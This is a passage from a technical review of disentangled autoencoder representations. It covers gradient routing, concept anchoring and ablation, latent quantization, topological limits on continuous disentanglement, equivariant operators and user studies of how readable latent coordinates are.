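*Gradient Routing* (2024) reports a more careful test, which assigned the digits 5 to 9 to the bottom half of an autoencoder's code. The test checked this split by reconstructing every digit with a decoder that received only the bottom half. The table gives some of the decoder's average losses over 20 runs.

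| Training | Loss on 0–4 | Loss on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing with regularisation | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Regularisation without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing without regularisation, separate decoders | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Trained only on 5–9, without regularisation | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing and regularisation, the bottom half held little usable information about the digits 0 to 4. The encoder in the last row was trained only on 5 to 9, yet it preserved enough detail to rebuild the other digits, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. This helps explain why routing alone, which controls which examples train a coordinate, was not enough to control what information the coordinate carries. The method also needs penalties that discourage the code from carrying more information than necessary.

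### Anchoring one concept and leaving the rest free

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026), Fraser and Wielopolski instead pull labelled examples towards a chosen place in the latent space. They aim to give a whole concept a known direction so that the concept can later be removed, whereas the anchor points described earlier for circular latent spaces fixed the positions of particular images.

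The test uses colours. An autoencoder compresses three numbers (the amounts of red, green and blue) into a code of four or five numbers, scaled to length 1. An extra penalty keeps different colours from crowding together. For samples labelled "red", the loss also contains

λ(1 − z·v)

where v is the first axis of the latent space and λ is a weight. The term is zero when the code points exactly along v.

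On average, only 83 of the 96,064 training samples (0.09%) had the label. The samples were repeated draws from just 512 colours, so each colour appeared about 188 times and pure red received the label about 15 times. The labels were therefore less scarce than the percentage suggests, but they were noisy. Pure red went unlabelled 92% of the time, and nearby colours sometimes received the label.

After training, the researchers removed red in two ways. Each time the network runs, suppression subtracts the part of the code that points towards red. Ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the first coordinate. If suppression turned red into middle grey, the mean squared error would be 0.25, and if ablation turned it into a random colour, the expected error would be 1/3. The table gives the measured increases.

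| Colour | Anchor only: suppression | Anchor only: ablation | Reserved coordinate: suppression | Reserved coordinate: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With only an anchor, ablation also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, because the network had encoded cyan on the negative half of the same coordinate. Suppression spared cyan because it acts only on codes that point towards red. To make ablation selective, the researchers reserved the coordinate for red by pushing all colours away from it early in training and then letting the anchor pull red back. This needed no extra labels, but it needed weights that changed during training, as the researchers found no fixed weights that worked well.

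These figures come from the most selective of the models with the best trade-offs among 60 runs. The researchers measured selectivity as how closely the damage to a colour followed its similarity to red, with an ideal R² of 1. Across runs, selectivity was consistently high for suppression (0.95 ± 0.02) but varied more for ablation with a reserved coordinate (0.86 ± 0.15). Someone who trains only one model may therefore get a less clean removal than the table shows.

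The method can also assign a block of coordinates to a single concept, which is necessary for a circular property. When the researchers confined vivid colours to two coordinates and then ablated both, the error rose by 0.16 to 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, but black, grey and white were unaffected.

Red is an unusually easy concept because it has an exact definition and a clear measure of similarity. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the work, describes testing on transformers, the networks behind language models, as the most pressing next step. In a transformer, information about an anchored concept might bypass the reserved place through other connections.

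### Codes with a fixed list of values

Some methods rely on an assumption about the code instead of extra data. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) gives each coordinate its own learned list of ten allowed values. The network rounds each number the encoder outputs to the nearest value on that coordinate's list before passing it to the decoder. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient through as if the step were absent. Strong weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters, favours simple encoders and decoders.

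The hearts example shows why this discourages rotated codes. If size and position each take ten evenly spaced values, ten allowed values per coordinate are enough for (s, h). But the sum s + h takes 19 values, so ten are not enough for the rotated coordinate a. The assumption still allows some mixtures, because a network could scramble the 100 combinations of size and position into another 10 × 10 grid. Hsu and colleagues use weight decay to discourage such complicated arrangements, but they do not prove that this works.

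They measured modularity, which is 1 if each coordinate carries information about only one factor. Their autoencoder averaged 0.76 over four datasets, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE and 0.40 for a plain autoencoder. The score fell to 0.63 without the strong weight decay and to 0.68 when all coordinates shared one list. Their autoencoder led by 0.95 to 0.59 on 3D-Shapes but only tied at 0.71 on Falcor3D, a set of rendered indoor scenes.

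A coordinate with ten values cannot represent every value of a factor with 40, so the network spreads such a factor over several coordinates. The network scored 0.50 for keeping each factor in one coordinate, slightly below the β-VAE's 0.55. Hsu and colleagues also worry that the method suits these benchmarks too well, since their factors are discrete and their images nearly free of noise. They say they do not fully understand why the method works.

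### Looking for a direction after training

A less demanding alternative is to train an ordinary autoencoder and then search its latent space for a concept. In 2022, researchers tried this with two VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They whitened a picture of a shoe, made a second version with two extra white pixels on top, and encoded both. The difference between the two codes gave a direction for shoe height.

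In the smaller VAE, moving along this direction made shoes roughly taller. In the larger one, it also made them brighter, and moving along a direction for brightness also made them taller. Making one direction perpendicular to the other did not separate the two effects.

Such failures are to be expected because rescaling the latent coordinates can change whether two directions are perpendicular, and the decoder can compensate so that the images stay the same. Perpendicular directions therefore need not have separate effects on the image. One could combine the two directions to keep brightness constant, but this would require a measure of brightness, and a nonlinear decoder might need a different combination for every shoe.

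### Does supervision find only what someone asked for?

Critics objected that the digit VAE's readable coordinates only recovered structure already supplied by the digit labels, which its developer needed to decide where to block the gradient. This objection is correct about using such codes for discovery, but it matters much less if the aim is to monitor or remove a concept that someone has already identified.

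Partial anchoring is a compromise that fixes one concept and leaves the others free. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes an earlier version of the colour experiment in which only red had a fixed position, yet the other main hues settled at regular intervals around a circle. This is modest evidence that the network discovered the circle, because training also pulled vivid colours towards a plane, and hues already form a loop in the red, green and blue values that the network received.

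*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, 2026) combines both approaches on a larger scale, in models that process images. The method keeps the more useful latents that a sparse autoencoder found without labels and adds latents for concepts the user chose. On average, it scored 32.1% higher on interpretability and 14.5% higher on steering the model's output than ordinary sparse autoencoders.

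The objection is weakest against methods in which researchers never name the factors. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues expected their network to return mass and charge, but it returned mass and the charge-to-mass ratio. Their choice of experiments still limited what it could find, because neither experiment's outcome depended on charge alone.

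## When separating factors makes the encoder discontinuous

Supervision can tie a coordinate to a chosen factor, but for some factors a fully separated code cannot also be continuous. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) prove this in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* for a broad family of image transformations that includes shifts and rotations. The angle of a single rotating heart shape can be encoded continuously on a ring. The discontinuity arises when the same ring has to encode the angles of many different objects, some of which look the same at several angles.

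### Orbits and three-pixel images

The orbit of an image is the set of all images that a given family of transformations can make from it. For example, if each image is a row of three pixels and the transformations are whole-pixel shifts that wrap around at the ends, the orbit of (1, 0, 0) consists of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

A separated code for these images has a position part and an identity part. A shift changes only the position part, as the group-based definition of Higgins and colleagues requires, and the identity part encodes which orbit the image belongs to. Bouchacourt and colleagues add that the position part must contain no information about the orbit. All orbits must therefore share the same three position codes, say A, B and C, and a shift by one pixel turns A into B, B into C and C into A.

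The black image (0, 0, 0) does not fit this scheme, because its orbit contains only one image. Suppose the encoder gives it position code A. Shifting it should change the code to B, but the shifted image is the same black image, so its code is still A. The same contradiction arises if we start from B or C, or use any uniform grey image, so no encoder can avoid it, whether continuous or not.

### The theorem and its assumptions

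The general theorem says that no continuous encoder can separate the action of a finite group on images from everything else. It assumes that

- the transformations form a finite group, such as ten rotations in steps of 36 degrees
- the inputs are all possible images of N pixels, with any real numbers as pixel values
- the encoder is continuous, and a continuous decoder recovers every image exactly
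- all orbits share the same position codes.

The three-pixel images show why this holds. The images (1 − t, t, 0) fade gradually from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) as t goes from 0 to 1. The position part starts at A and ends at B, with no values in between, so it must jump. None of the images in this fade is uniform, so the encoder is discontinuous even if the black image is left out.

Much of this depends on the last assumption. Suppose A, B and C lie on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the position part may take any value on that circle. The image (½, ½, 0) could then have the code 60 degrees, halfway between A and B. More generally, the code for an image (x₁, x₂, x₃) can be the direction of the sum of three arrows that point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with the pixel values as their lengths. This code is continuous except at uniform images, where the arrows cancel.

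The new code is not fully separated by the theorem's standard, because a value of 60 degrees shows that the image is not a shifted copy of (1, 0, 0). Few readers would mind such a small violation, so the serious obstacle for these tiny images is the ones that a shift leaves unchanged.

### The nearly symmetric triangle

Images that are almost symmetric cause trouble too. Draw an equilateral triangle and add a tiny bump to one corner. A turn of 120 degrees moves the bump to another corner and changes nothing else. Suppose that the images before and after the turn are a distance of 0.01 apart. If the angle has a ring of radius 1 to itself, their codes must lie 120 degrees apart on that ring, which is a straight-line distance of

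2 sin 60° ≈ 1.73

Somewhere between the two images, the encoder's slope must therefore be at least 1.73/0.01, or about 173. There, pixel noise of size 0.001 could turn the code by about 10 degrees. A bump a tenth as large requires a slope of about 1,730, and at the exact triangle no finite slope is enough.

Treating exact triangles as a special case does not remove the discontinuity. The code for an exact triangle could go round the ring once every 120 degrees, or three times in a full turn. But the code for a bumped triangle goes round only once, however small the bump. The number of circuits is a whole number, so it cannot change gradually from one to three as the bump shrinks.

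Bouchacourt and colleagues also argue that the identity part cannot be differentiable at a symmetric image. A bump on the top corner and the same bump on the left corner give two images in one orbit, so both must change the identity part equally. If the identity part is differentiable, half a bump on each corner has the same effect to first order, although that image belongs to a different orbit. The identity part could still distinguish the two orbits through second-order differences, so this argument does not rule out differentiability. For example, x² is smooth and has the same value at x and −x, but it still distinguishes numbers of different sizes. These second-order differences are tiny, though. For a bump of 0.01 they are around 0.0001, so a decoder would need to be very sensitive to use them.

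### Digits and random shapes

To see whether such problems appear in practice, the researchers rotated handwritten digits from MNIST to ten angles. They trained a VAE, a β-VAE and a variant by Burgess and colleagues whose capacity grows during training. When the data contained only fours, all three models mostly succeeded, and changing one coordinate turned the digit through a range of orientations. With all ten digits, none of the models separated rotation from shape. Rotating an image changed many coordinates, and principal component analysis showed that these changes did not lie in a small subspace, even one not aligned with the coordinate axes.

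These models had no labels, so they could have failed simply because unlabelled images do not determine the factors. A supervised model is a better test. It received pairs of images and the angle between them, and worked as follows:

1. Encode the first image.
2. Rotate the first two coordinates by the known angle and leave all the others unchanged.
3. Decode the result and compare it with the second image.

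This model handled most digits but failed on some. The researchers then made 2,000 shapes, each by joining five random points with straight lines, and again used ten angles. For many of these shapes, the model drew a stereotyped shape instead of the one it was given. Horizontal and vertical shifts produced similar failures.

The theorem does not fully explain this result. Shapes made from five random points are rarely symmetric, and a continuous solution can still exist for a finite collection of shapes, though it may be very steep. Bouchacourt and colleagues accept that a larger model with more training might have succeeded.

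Training can also create breaks in a circular latent space, and Esmaeili and colleagues explain one common way this happens. Their network produces two numbers and projects them onto the latent circle. When an L-shaped block, which has no symmetry, turned through a full circle, these numbers often traced a figure of eight. The projection cuts this curve into two arcs, with a jump each time the curve crosses the centre. Gradual training cannot untwist the figure, because one arc would have to pass through the other, and different images would share a code on the way. With β = 4, only 2 of 15 runs ended with a continuous encoder.

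### Operators on the whole code

Bouchacourt and colleagues propose dropping the requirement that rotation have its own coordinates. They keep equivariance, the first condition of Higgins and colleagues' definition, which requires every transformation of the images to have a matching operation on the codes, called an operator. A distributed operator may change all the coordinates. A separated code is the special case in which each operator changes only a few.

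Their example is the shift operator. For ten rotations, it divides the code into blocks of ten numbers. When the image turns by k steps, every number moves k places along its block, and numbers that pass the end return to the start. The three-pixel images are already such a code, with one block of three. A shift turns (a, b, c) into (c, a, b) and leaves (0, 0, 0) unchanged, so the black image no longer causes a conflict.

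An equivalent form of the operator shows how it handles the triangle. In this form, the code is a list of points in a plane, each turning about the centre at its own rate. When the image turns by θ, some points stay still, some turn by θ, others by 2θ, and so on. Suppose the images turn in twelve steps of 30 degrees. A turn of 120 degrees leaves an exact triangle unchanged, so any point that turns by θ must sit at the centre. For the bumped triangle, such a point can lie slightly off the centre, say by 0.01. The 120-degree turn then moves it by 0.017 instead of 1.73, so the encoder doesn't need a steep slope.

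The shift operator also works with a linear encoder. By a standard theorem, two families of matrices for the same finite group are related by a change of coordinates exactly when corresponding matrices have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). A rotation that moves every pixel has trace 0, and so does the shift operator. Image rotations only approximately move every pixel, since the centre stays in place.

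The researchers measured the mean squared error on test images, with the angle or distance either given to the model or inferred from the pair:

| Data | Separated operator | Shift operator, amount given | Shift operator, amount inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated shapes | 0.0208 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| Horizontally shifted shapes | 0.0352 | 0.0052 | 0.0097 |
| Vertically shifted shapes | 0.0353 | 0.0052 | 0.0115 |
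| Rotated digits | 0.0660 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |

A stack of three shift operators, with linear layers between them, also handled rotation combined with both kinds of shift. Its error was 0.0049 on the shapes and 0.0040 on the digits.

However, comparing linear networks unfairly favours the shift operator. An operator that rotates only two coordinates, by 36 degrees, has a trace of about N − 0.4 rather than 0, so a linear encoder with this operator must fail for reasons unrelated to continuity. The nonlinear model that drew stereotyped shapes is fairer evidence against separation.

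### What a reader loses

With a distributed operator, no single coordinate gives an object's angle, and turning the object changes almost every number in its code. The code is still useful for editing, because a reader can turn the object by applying the operator to its code and decoding the result. The points in the plane don't give the angle directly either, because their directions depend on the object's shape as well as its angle. For example, two different upright shapes generally have different directions.

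The new definition of disentanglement also does not guarantee that a person can understand the code. Suppose the encoder returns the pixels unchanged, and the operators are the original rotations and shifts of the image. This code is perfectly equivariant and has one operator for each transformation, so it counts as disentangled, but it is no easier to interpret than the original pixels.

A search can recover the angle, but it needs the operator and a set of labelled examples. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) encode images whose angles they know and use the operator to turn each code back to the standard angle. For a new image, they try every possible rotation and choose the one that brings its code closest to these reference codes.

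Their experiments also show that the operator helps a model recognise digits transformed in ways it did not see in training. They trained on digits rotated by at most 72 degrees in either direction and tested on all ten angles. Accuracy stayed nearly flat with an operator but dropped sharply beyond the training range without one. In another test, a model trained on digits shifted either horizontally or vertically still recognised most digits shifted in both directions. The network could learn the operator, given only a loose assumption that the transformation eventually repeats. The images were simple digits on chequered backgrounds, however, and Dinh and Deny note that nobody has shown such methods to work outside the training range on large, complex datasets.

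### If the data contain no symmetric objects

One objection to the theorem is that it covers all possible images, while a real dataset may contain no symmetric ones. If the data consist of hearts and L-shapes at every angle, they form two separate loops. A continuous encoder can then represent angle on one ring, shared by both shapes, and shape in another coordinate.

*Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* (Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues, 2022) builds codes of this form, with one part for an object's class and another for its pose (its position or orientation). Given the transformations between pairs of images, the method guarantees codes that are disentangled and lose no information, provided no input is symmetric. The guarantee is for a one-to-one match between images and codes, but that match need not be continuous.

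Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that continuity can fail even without symmetric inputs. They ask when a continuous rule can turn every input to a standard pose, which amounts to assigning each input a pose. In one case, the input is a pair of labelled points that rotate together about a centre. Unless both points are at the centre, any turn short of a full circle changes the pair, so the pair is not symmetric. Yet every rule for assigning these pairs a pose is discontinuous somewhere. The obvious rule, which takes the direction of the first point as the angle, is discontinuous where that point reaches the centre, even though the second point still shows how far the pair has turned.

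For finite groups, their result applies when the asymmetric inputs are connected, meaning that any one can change gradually into any other without becoming symmetric along the way. The fade from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) is such a path. The objection therefore holds for a small set of clearly asymmetric objects, but not for handwriting or other data in which shapes vary continuously and can blend into rotated copies of themselves.

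### If approximate separation is enough

Errors in a code may be tolerable if they occur only near symmetric objects. Xiang and Li (2020) measured how large such errors can be in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*. Their networks estimated the orientation of a cloud of points in space, ignoring the order of the points. They tested one cloud with no symmetry and another that looked the same after a half turn about any of three axes. For the symmetric cloud, they accepted any of the equivalent orientations as correct.

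| Cloud | Network's output | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symmetry | One orientation | 1.0° | 3.7° |
| Symmetric | One orientation | 4.5° | 115.6° |
| Symmetric | Best of four orientations | 0.7° | 3.1° |

All these networks used the six-number code, which represents rotations continuously. This code was not enough for the symmetric cloud, even though several answers were correct. Like a turning square, the cloud looks the same again before it has completed a full turn, so the estimated rotation has to jump back.

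The average error of 4.5 degrees would satisfy many users. Someone sorting objects by angle may never notice the rare large errors, but a user checking one particular object can't tell from its coordinate alone whether the error is large.

The last row of the table uses four estimators and a classifier that chooses between them. Each estimator is continuous and wrong in some region, but no point lies in all four regions. For an angle in the plane, two estimators are enough, one that is wrong near 0 degrees and one that is wrong near 180. There is still a jump when the classifier switches estimators, but the user can see which one is active.

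### Encoders that return several poses

Another approach is to let the encoder return several angles, such as all three equally good ones for an exactly equilateral triangle. *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers* (Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) does this with a network called EquIN, which outputs a fixed number of poses and, separately, three numbers that identify the object. EquIN trains on pairs of images and the rotation between them. It rotates the first image's poses by that amount, and the loss penalizes any difference from the second image's poses. A further penalty pulls each image's poses together so that surplus ones coincide.

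To test the codes, the researchers rotated the code of one image by the known amount and checked whether the nearest code in a random batch of 20 belonged to the correct second image. The table shows how often it did.

| Images | One pose | Several poses |
|---|---|---|
| One to five arrows in a star | 0.37 | 0.88 (5 poses) |
| The same with coloured arrows | 0.43 | 0.98 (10 poses) |
| Rendered everyday objects | 0.54 | 0.92 (4 poses) |
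| Tetrahedron, cube and icosahedron | 0.12 | 0.80 (80 poses) |

The network needs at least as many poses as the object has symmetries. An icosahedron has 60, and with only 24 poses the network did hardly better on the three solids than with one. The method cannot handle cones, cylinders or spheres, because they have infinitely many symmetries. Another model, which uses a distributed operator that rotates the whole code as a three-dimensional grid, reached similar scores (0.92 on the first set of arrows and 0.77 on the solids), but EquIN's poses are easier to interpret because they are still angles.

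Letting the encoder return a set of poses removes the contradiction at the exact triangle, but not the discontinuity between it and slightly bumped triangles. If each set is as small as possible, a bumped triangle has one pose and an exact triangle has three, so two poses disappear as soon as a bump appears. The encoder could return three poses for both, but then it would no longer record which corner has the bump.

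Dym and colleagues solve this by giving the poses weights. For a set of points in the plane, each point contributes the pose in which it lies on the positive horizontal axis. The weight of that pose falls to zero as the point approaches the centre, where its direction is undefined, so poses can enter and leave the set without a jump. For the bumped triangle, such an encoder could output 0, 120 and 240 degrees, with slightly more weight on the first.

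They tested weighted sets on a related problem, the order of points in a list. They converted each handwritten digit into 100 points in random order and trained a network to recognise it. Sorting the points from left to right, which is discontinuous when two points swap places, gave 85.6% accuracy. The better of two weighted methods reached 88.7% when they averaged 25 samples from the set, but only 74.2% with one sample. The gain was modest and required many evaluations of the network.

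Esmaeili and colleagues use several candidate poses to help training instead. Their encoder outputs a distribution over the circle that can have several peaks, and the highest peak serves as the code. A small change in the network's parameters can then move the code to a distant peak, which lets training escape from a figure of eight. This raised the number of continuous encoders from 2 to 9 out of 15 for the L-shaped block, but for a teapot it gave 13 out of 15, fewer than the 15 from an ordinary VAE.

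### Factors that do not form a group

Many real factors fall outside the theorem because their changes do not form a group. Rotating a solid object in a photograph hides some surfaces and reveals others, so the picture alone lacks the information needed to undo the rotation. Changes of facial expression and the movement of one object among several do not fit easily either. Bouchacourt and colleagues acknowledge these limits, which also apply to their remedy, the shift operator, because they derived it from finite group theory. But they point to earlier work in which a similar operator learned to rotate solid objects.

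The conflict can arise even without a finite group, if a factor is undefined at some inputs. For example, grey has no hue. Suppose a code places hue on a ring of radius 1, and a slightly reddish grey and a slightly greenish-blue grey are 0.01 apart. Their hues are opposite, so their codes are 2 apart, and the encoder's slope must reach 200. The horizontal position of a heart in dSprites doesn't cause this problem, because every image in the dataset contains a shape and so position is always defined.

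## Whether people can understand the coordinates

A code that separates the factors can still be hard to read. Suppose a coordinate depends only on a heart's size, but the six sizes in dSprites, from smallest to largest, get the values 3, 6, 1, 5, 2 and 4. If no other coordinate holds any information about size, MIG gives this code a perfect score for size. But someone who has seen the values for the two smallest hearts cannot guess the value for the next one.

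Disentanglement depends on how a code relates to the factors behind the data, while readability also depends on the reader. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) notes that the two tend to go together for images and sounds, because people are good at working out how such data are produced. For unfamiliar kinds of data, the true factors may mean nothing to a person.

### When a name carries over

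*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines readability in terms of communication. A person and a machine can communicate through a code if concepts with the same name mean the same thing to both. Readability therefore depends on the reader. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. A person's concepts can also differ from the factors that produced the data, since people can tell whether an apple is red without knowing how it ripened.

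To see how names get attached, imagine that a person has a knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the code. They turn the size knob and watch the display. If one coordinate responds, they call it "size", and the name is useful if it still fits hearts they have not yet tried. Marconato and colleagues call the code aligned with the person's concepts if two conditions hold:

1. Each coordinate depends on only one concept and does not move when the others change.
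2. As that concept increases, the coordinate on average always rises or always falls.

They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second condition rules out the shuffled sizes and the position code from the first section, which climbs towards 1 at the centre of the canvas and then drops to 0. It still allows a reversed or stretched scale. Two coordinates may represent the same concept, as when one gives a temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit.

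Alignment reduces the number of examples a person needs to learn what the coordinates mean. With ten yes-or-no concepts, a person can match an aligned code to their own vocabulary in ten trials by changing each concept once. If the code scrambles the concepts in an arbitrary but reversible way, they may need an example of each of the 1,024 combinations.

A coordinate's name can also be misleading without any visible sign. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns coordinates for shape and size from labelled dSprites images, all with the shape in the centre. When the shapes later appear near two opposite corners, a classifier can use the "shape" and "size" coordinates alone to tell which corner a shape is near, with better than chance accuracy. This is called concept leakage. Someone reading the "size" coordinate would also be reading position, and could not have known this from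 the training labels. An aligned code cannot leak in this way, but a code that is aligned on the training images can lose its alignment on new ones.

The second condition is too strict for angles, because a number that rises throughout a full turn cannot return to its starting value. The definition therefore has a looser version for blocks of coordinates. A block may mix the numbers that describe one concept, as polar coordinates do for position, as long as the person can predict how the block will change. There is no mathematical definition of which changes a person can predict, and Marconato and colleagues leave that to user studies.

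They do not claim that alignment guarantees understanding, since a reader can still be inattentive or overwhelmed. Alignment also does not have to be perfect. People often understand each other without agreeing exactly on what words mean, and explaining why an apple counts as ripe requires a reliable code for red but not for blue.

### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Two years before this definition appeared, Ross and colleagues directly tested how well people can use the coordinates of autoencoders. Participants saw a starting image and a target image, both generated by the same decoder, and tried to make the starting image match the target by moving sliders, one for each coordinate. On dSprites, a match meant 90% agreement between the two images, and participants could skip a question after 30 seconds without success.

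This task reverses the example of the imaginary knobs, because the person moves the coordinates and watches the image. It therefore tests the decoder, not the encoder.

The first study used dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that are each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. Like dSprites, Sinelines has five factors: the line's slope and height, and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered five questions about each of three models. The models were a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a decoder that takes the true factors as its code, so its sliders control size, position and so on by design. All three codes had five coordinates.

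The table gives the average share of questions that participants solved, alongside the DCI disentanglement score, which measures how far each coordinate specialises in one factor. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 7.

| Data | Model | DCI | Solved | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
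| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

DCI ranks the models in the same order as people's success does, which supports using it as a rough guide to readability. But there are only three models per dataset, and the two measures do not rise proportionally. On dSprites, moving from the plain autoencoder to the VAE raises DCI by 0.26 and the share of questions solved by 0.36. Moving from the VAE to the true factors raises DCI by 0.60 but the share solved by only 0.24. Even with perfectly separated factors, people failed on a quarter of the dSprites questions.

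The VAEs for dSprites and Sinelines have the same DCI score, but people found the dSprites one much harder to understand. This may be because two of its coordinates moved the shape diagonally and along curved paths, which an early participant found confusing. On Sinelines, another participant quickly found one slider for slope and another for height, and struggled only with the wave. DCI averages over coordinates, so it does not distinguish a code with a few clear coordinates from one in which most are slightly mixed.

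The second study used MNIST digits, for which nobody knows the true factors, so there is no DCI score. Each of 105 people worked with one model and tried to rebuild seven digits. The standard was looser, at 75% agreement. All the models in the table are autoencoders except InfoGAN, which learns to generate images by training against a second network. Each model has five continuous coordinates.

| Model | Solved | Difficulty |
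|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.38 | 5.6 |
| VAE | 0.40 | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 0.73 | 3.4 |

The semi-supervised model was trained with the digit labels and has an extra control that lets people choose the digit directly. Its lead is therefore partly due to the labels, and every participant in an earlier round of interviews said this control helped a lot. The β-TCVAE had no labels, so its lead over the ordinary VAE is better evidence that penalizing dependence between coordinates makes real images easier to control. That evidence is modest, because with 15 people per model the difference of 0.22 is only about twice its standard error. The ordinary VAE was hardly better than the plain autoencoder, although VAEs are reputed to have more readable codes.

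With ten continuous coordinates, the averages barely changed, at 0.35 for the plain autoencoder and 0.71 for the semi-supervised model. These averages favor the plain autoencoder because Ross and colleagues counted only people who had rebuilt at least one digit, who made up 88% of those who tried the semi-supervised model but 42% of those who tried the plain one. Among those counted, the typical participant solved one digit in seven with the plain autoencoder and six in seven with the semi-supervised model.

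### The names people gave

Participants could solve the task without understanding the coordinates. The screen showed the percentage of agreement, and participants who could make no sense of a slider moved it until the percentage stopped rising, then went on to the next. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. People could therefore have solved the 38% they did with the plain autoencoder without understanding any of its coordinates.

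To find out what people did understand, Ross and colleagues asked ten computer science students to think aloud as they worked with three of the digit models, and to name the sliders if they could. Five students used the five-coordinate versions and five used the ten-coordinate ones. On average, only about 20% could name any coordinate of the plain autoencoder, whereas everyone named at least one coordinate of each of the other two models. These are the names for some of the sliders in the five-coordinate versions:

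| Model | Names for one slider |
|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | "thickness" (one person) |
| β-TCVAE | "3-5-6", "3-5-blob", "add bottom left" |
| β-TCVAE | "6-7", "7-6?", "ccw" |
| Semi-supervised | "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate", "ccw", "skew rotate cw/ccw" |
| Semi-supervised | "up", "Widthish", "paint white", "rotate cw, change focus" |

By the name-transfer account, "6-7" is a poor name even if two people choose it independently, because it describes what the slider does to some digits and you can't predict from it what the slider will do to a 4. "Rotation" can apply to any digit. The β-TCVAE has no separate control for the digit, so its continuous coordinates have to encode both the digit and its writing style.

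The last row shows that several people can name a slider without agreeing on what it does. Some of the agreement in the ten-coordinate versions was trivial, because several sliders did almost nothing and people labelled them "nothing" or "ignore".

The students only partly understood the best model. When asked whether they understood what many of the coordinates meant, they gave the five-coordinate semi-supervised model an average of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for the plain autoencoder. The semi-supervised model's rating fell to 2.4 with ten coordinates, although people in the larger study could still solve the questions based on it. No student claimed to understand the model completely.

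### Why questions about single coordinates misled

Ross and colleagues also tried a more obvious test, asking people about one coordinate at a time. They showed people an image and asked whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, with either traversals or groups of example images as a guide. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

On Sinelines with example images, people were right 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Two flaws in the test explain most of this gap, so it is weak evidence that the plain autoencoder's entangled code was easier to understand. The plain autoencoder's examples of low and high values varied so little that people could match pictures without understanding what the coordinate meant. For the true factors, some questions were almost impossible to answer, and accuracy fell close to chance on rotation and phase.

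Both of these factors run through a full circle, so the lowest and highest values produce nearly the same picture. With hearts, people could still do better than chance. The medium value is a half turn, which is easy to recognise, so a careful person who guesses between low and high should be right two-thirds of the time. But squares and ellipses look the same after a half turn, so all three answers fit them equally well. The failure therefore doesn't show whether people understand rotation. It disappears in the slider task, because both ends of the slider produce the same heart and either counts as correct.

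When participants viewed traversals, they answered questions about vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moves in the same direction as the row of frames. The layout of the frames may therefore make a factor seem clearer or more obscure than it is.

### Fewer images to search

The slider results may instead have arisen because people moved the sliders more or less at random with every model and did better by chance with models that can produce only a narrow range of images. A plain autoencoder reconstructs new digits more accurately than a β-TCVAE does, so it can presumably produce a wider variety of them, and a random search would take longer.

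Ross and colleagues accept that this may play some part, but they give two counterexamples, using reconstruction error as a rough measure of range. On MNIST, the semi-supervised model had a lower error than the β-TCVAE (20.8 against 25.4), so people had more images to search, yet they did better with it. On Sinelines, the true-factor decoder had no error and the highest success rate.

The MNIST example is weak because a control that selects the digit shortens even a random search. The dSprites results do not help either, because the error rises in the same order as people's success, from 6.5 for the plain autoencoder to 8.1 for the VAE and 8.9 for the true factors. The Sinelines example is much stronger because it has the widest range of curves and no shortcut, and people still did best.

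People's behavior is also evidence that they weren't searching at random. When they understood the sliders, they knew which way to move each one and could set it in a single pass. They also improved most consistently between early and later questions with the true factors and the semi-supervised model, whereas people searching at random would have no reason to improve.

### Evidence since 2021

Few later studies have asked people to interpret the coordinates of autoencoders, and the closest ones changed the model, the task or both.

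The best evidence from realistic images comes from a marketing study. In *Generative Interpretable Visual Design*, Sisodia, Burnap and Kumar (2024) trained a VAE on images of 6,187 auctioned watches. They penalised dependence between the coordinates and also trained the code to predict each watch's brand, period and type of movement. Six of the 20 coordinates visibly changed the watch, and the researchers named them dial size, dial colour, dial shape, strap colour, rim colour and knob size.

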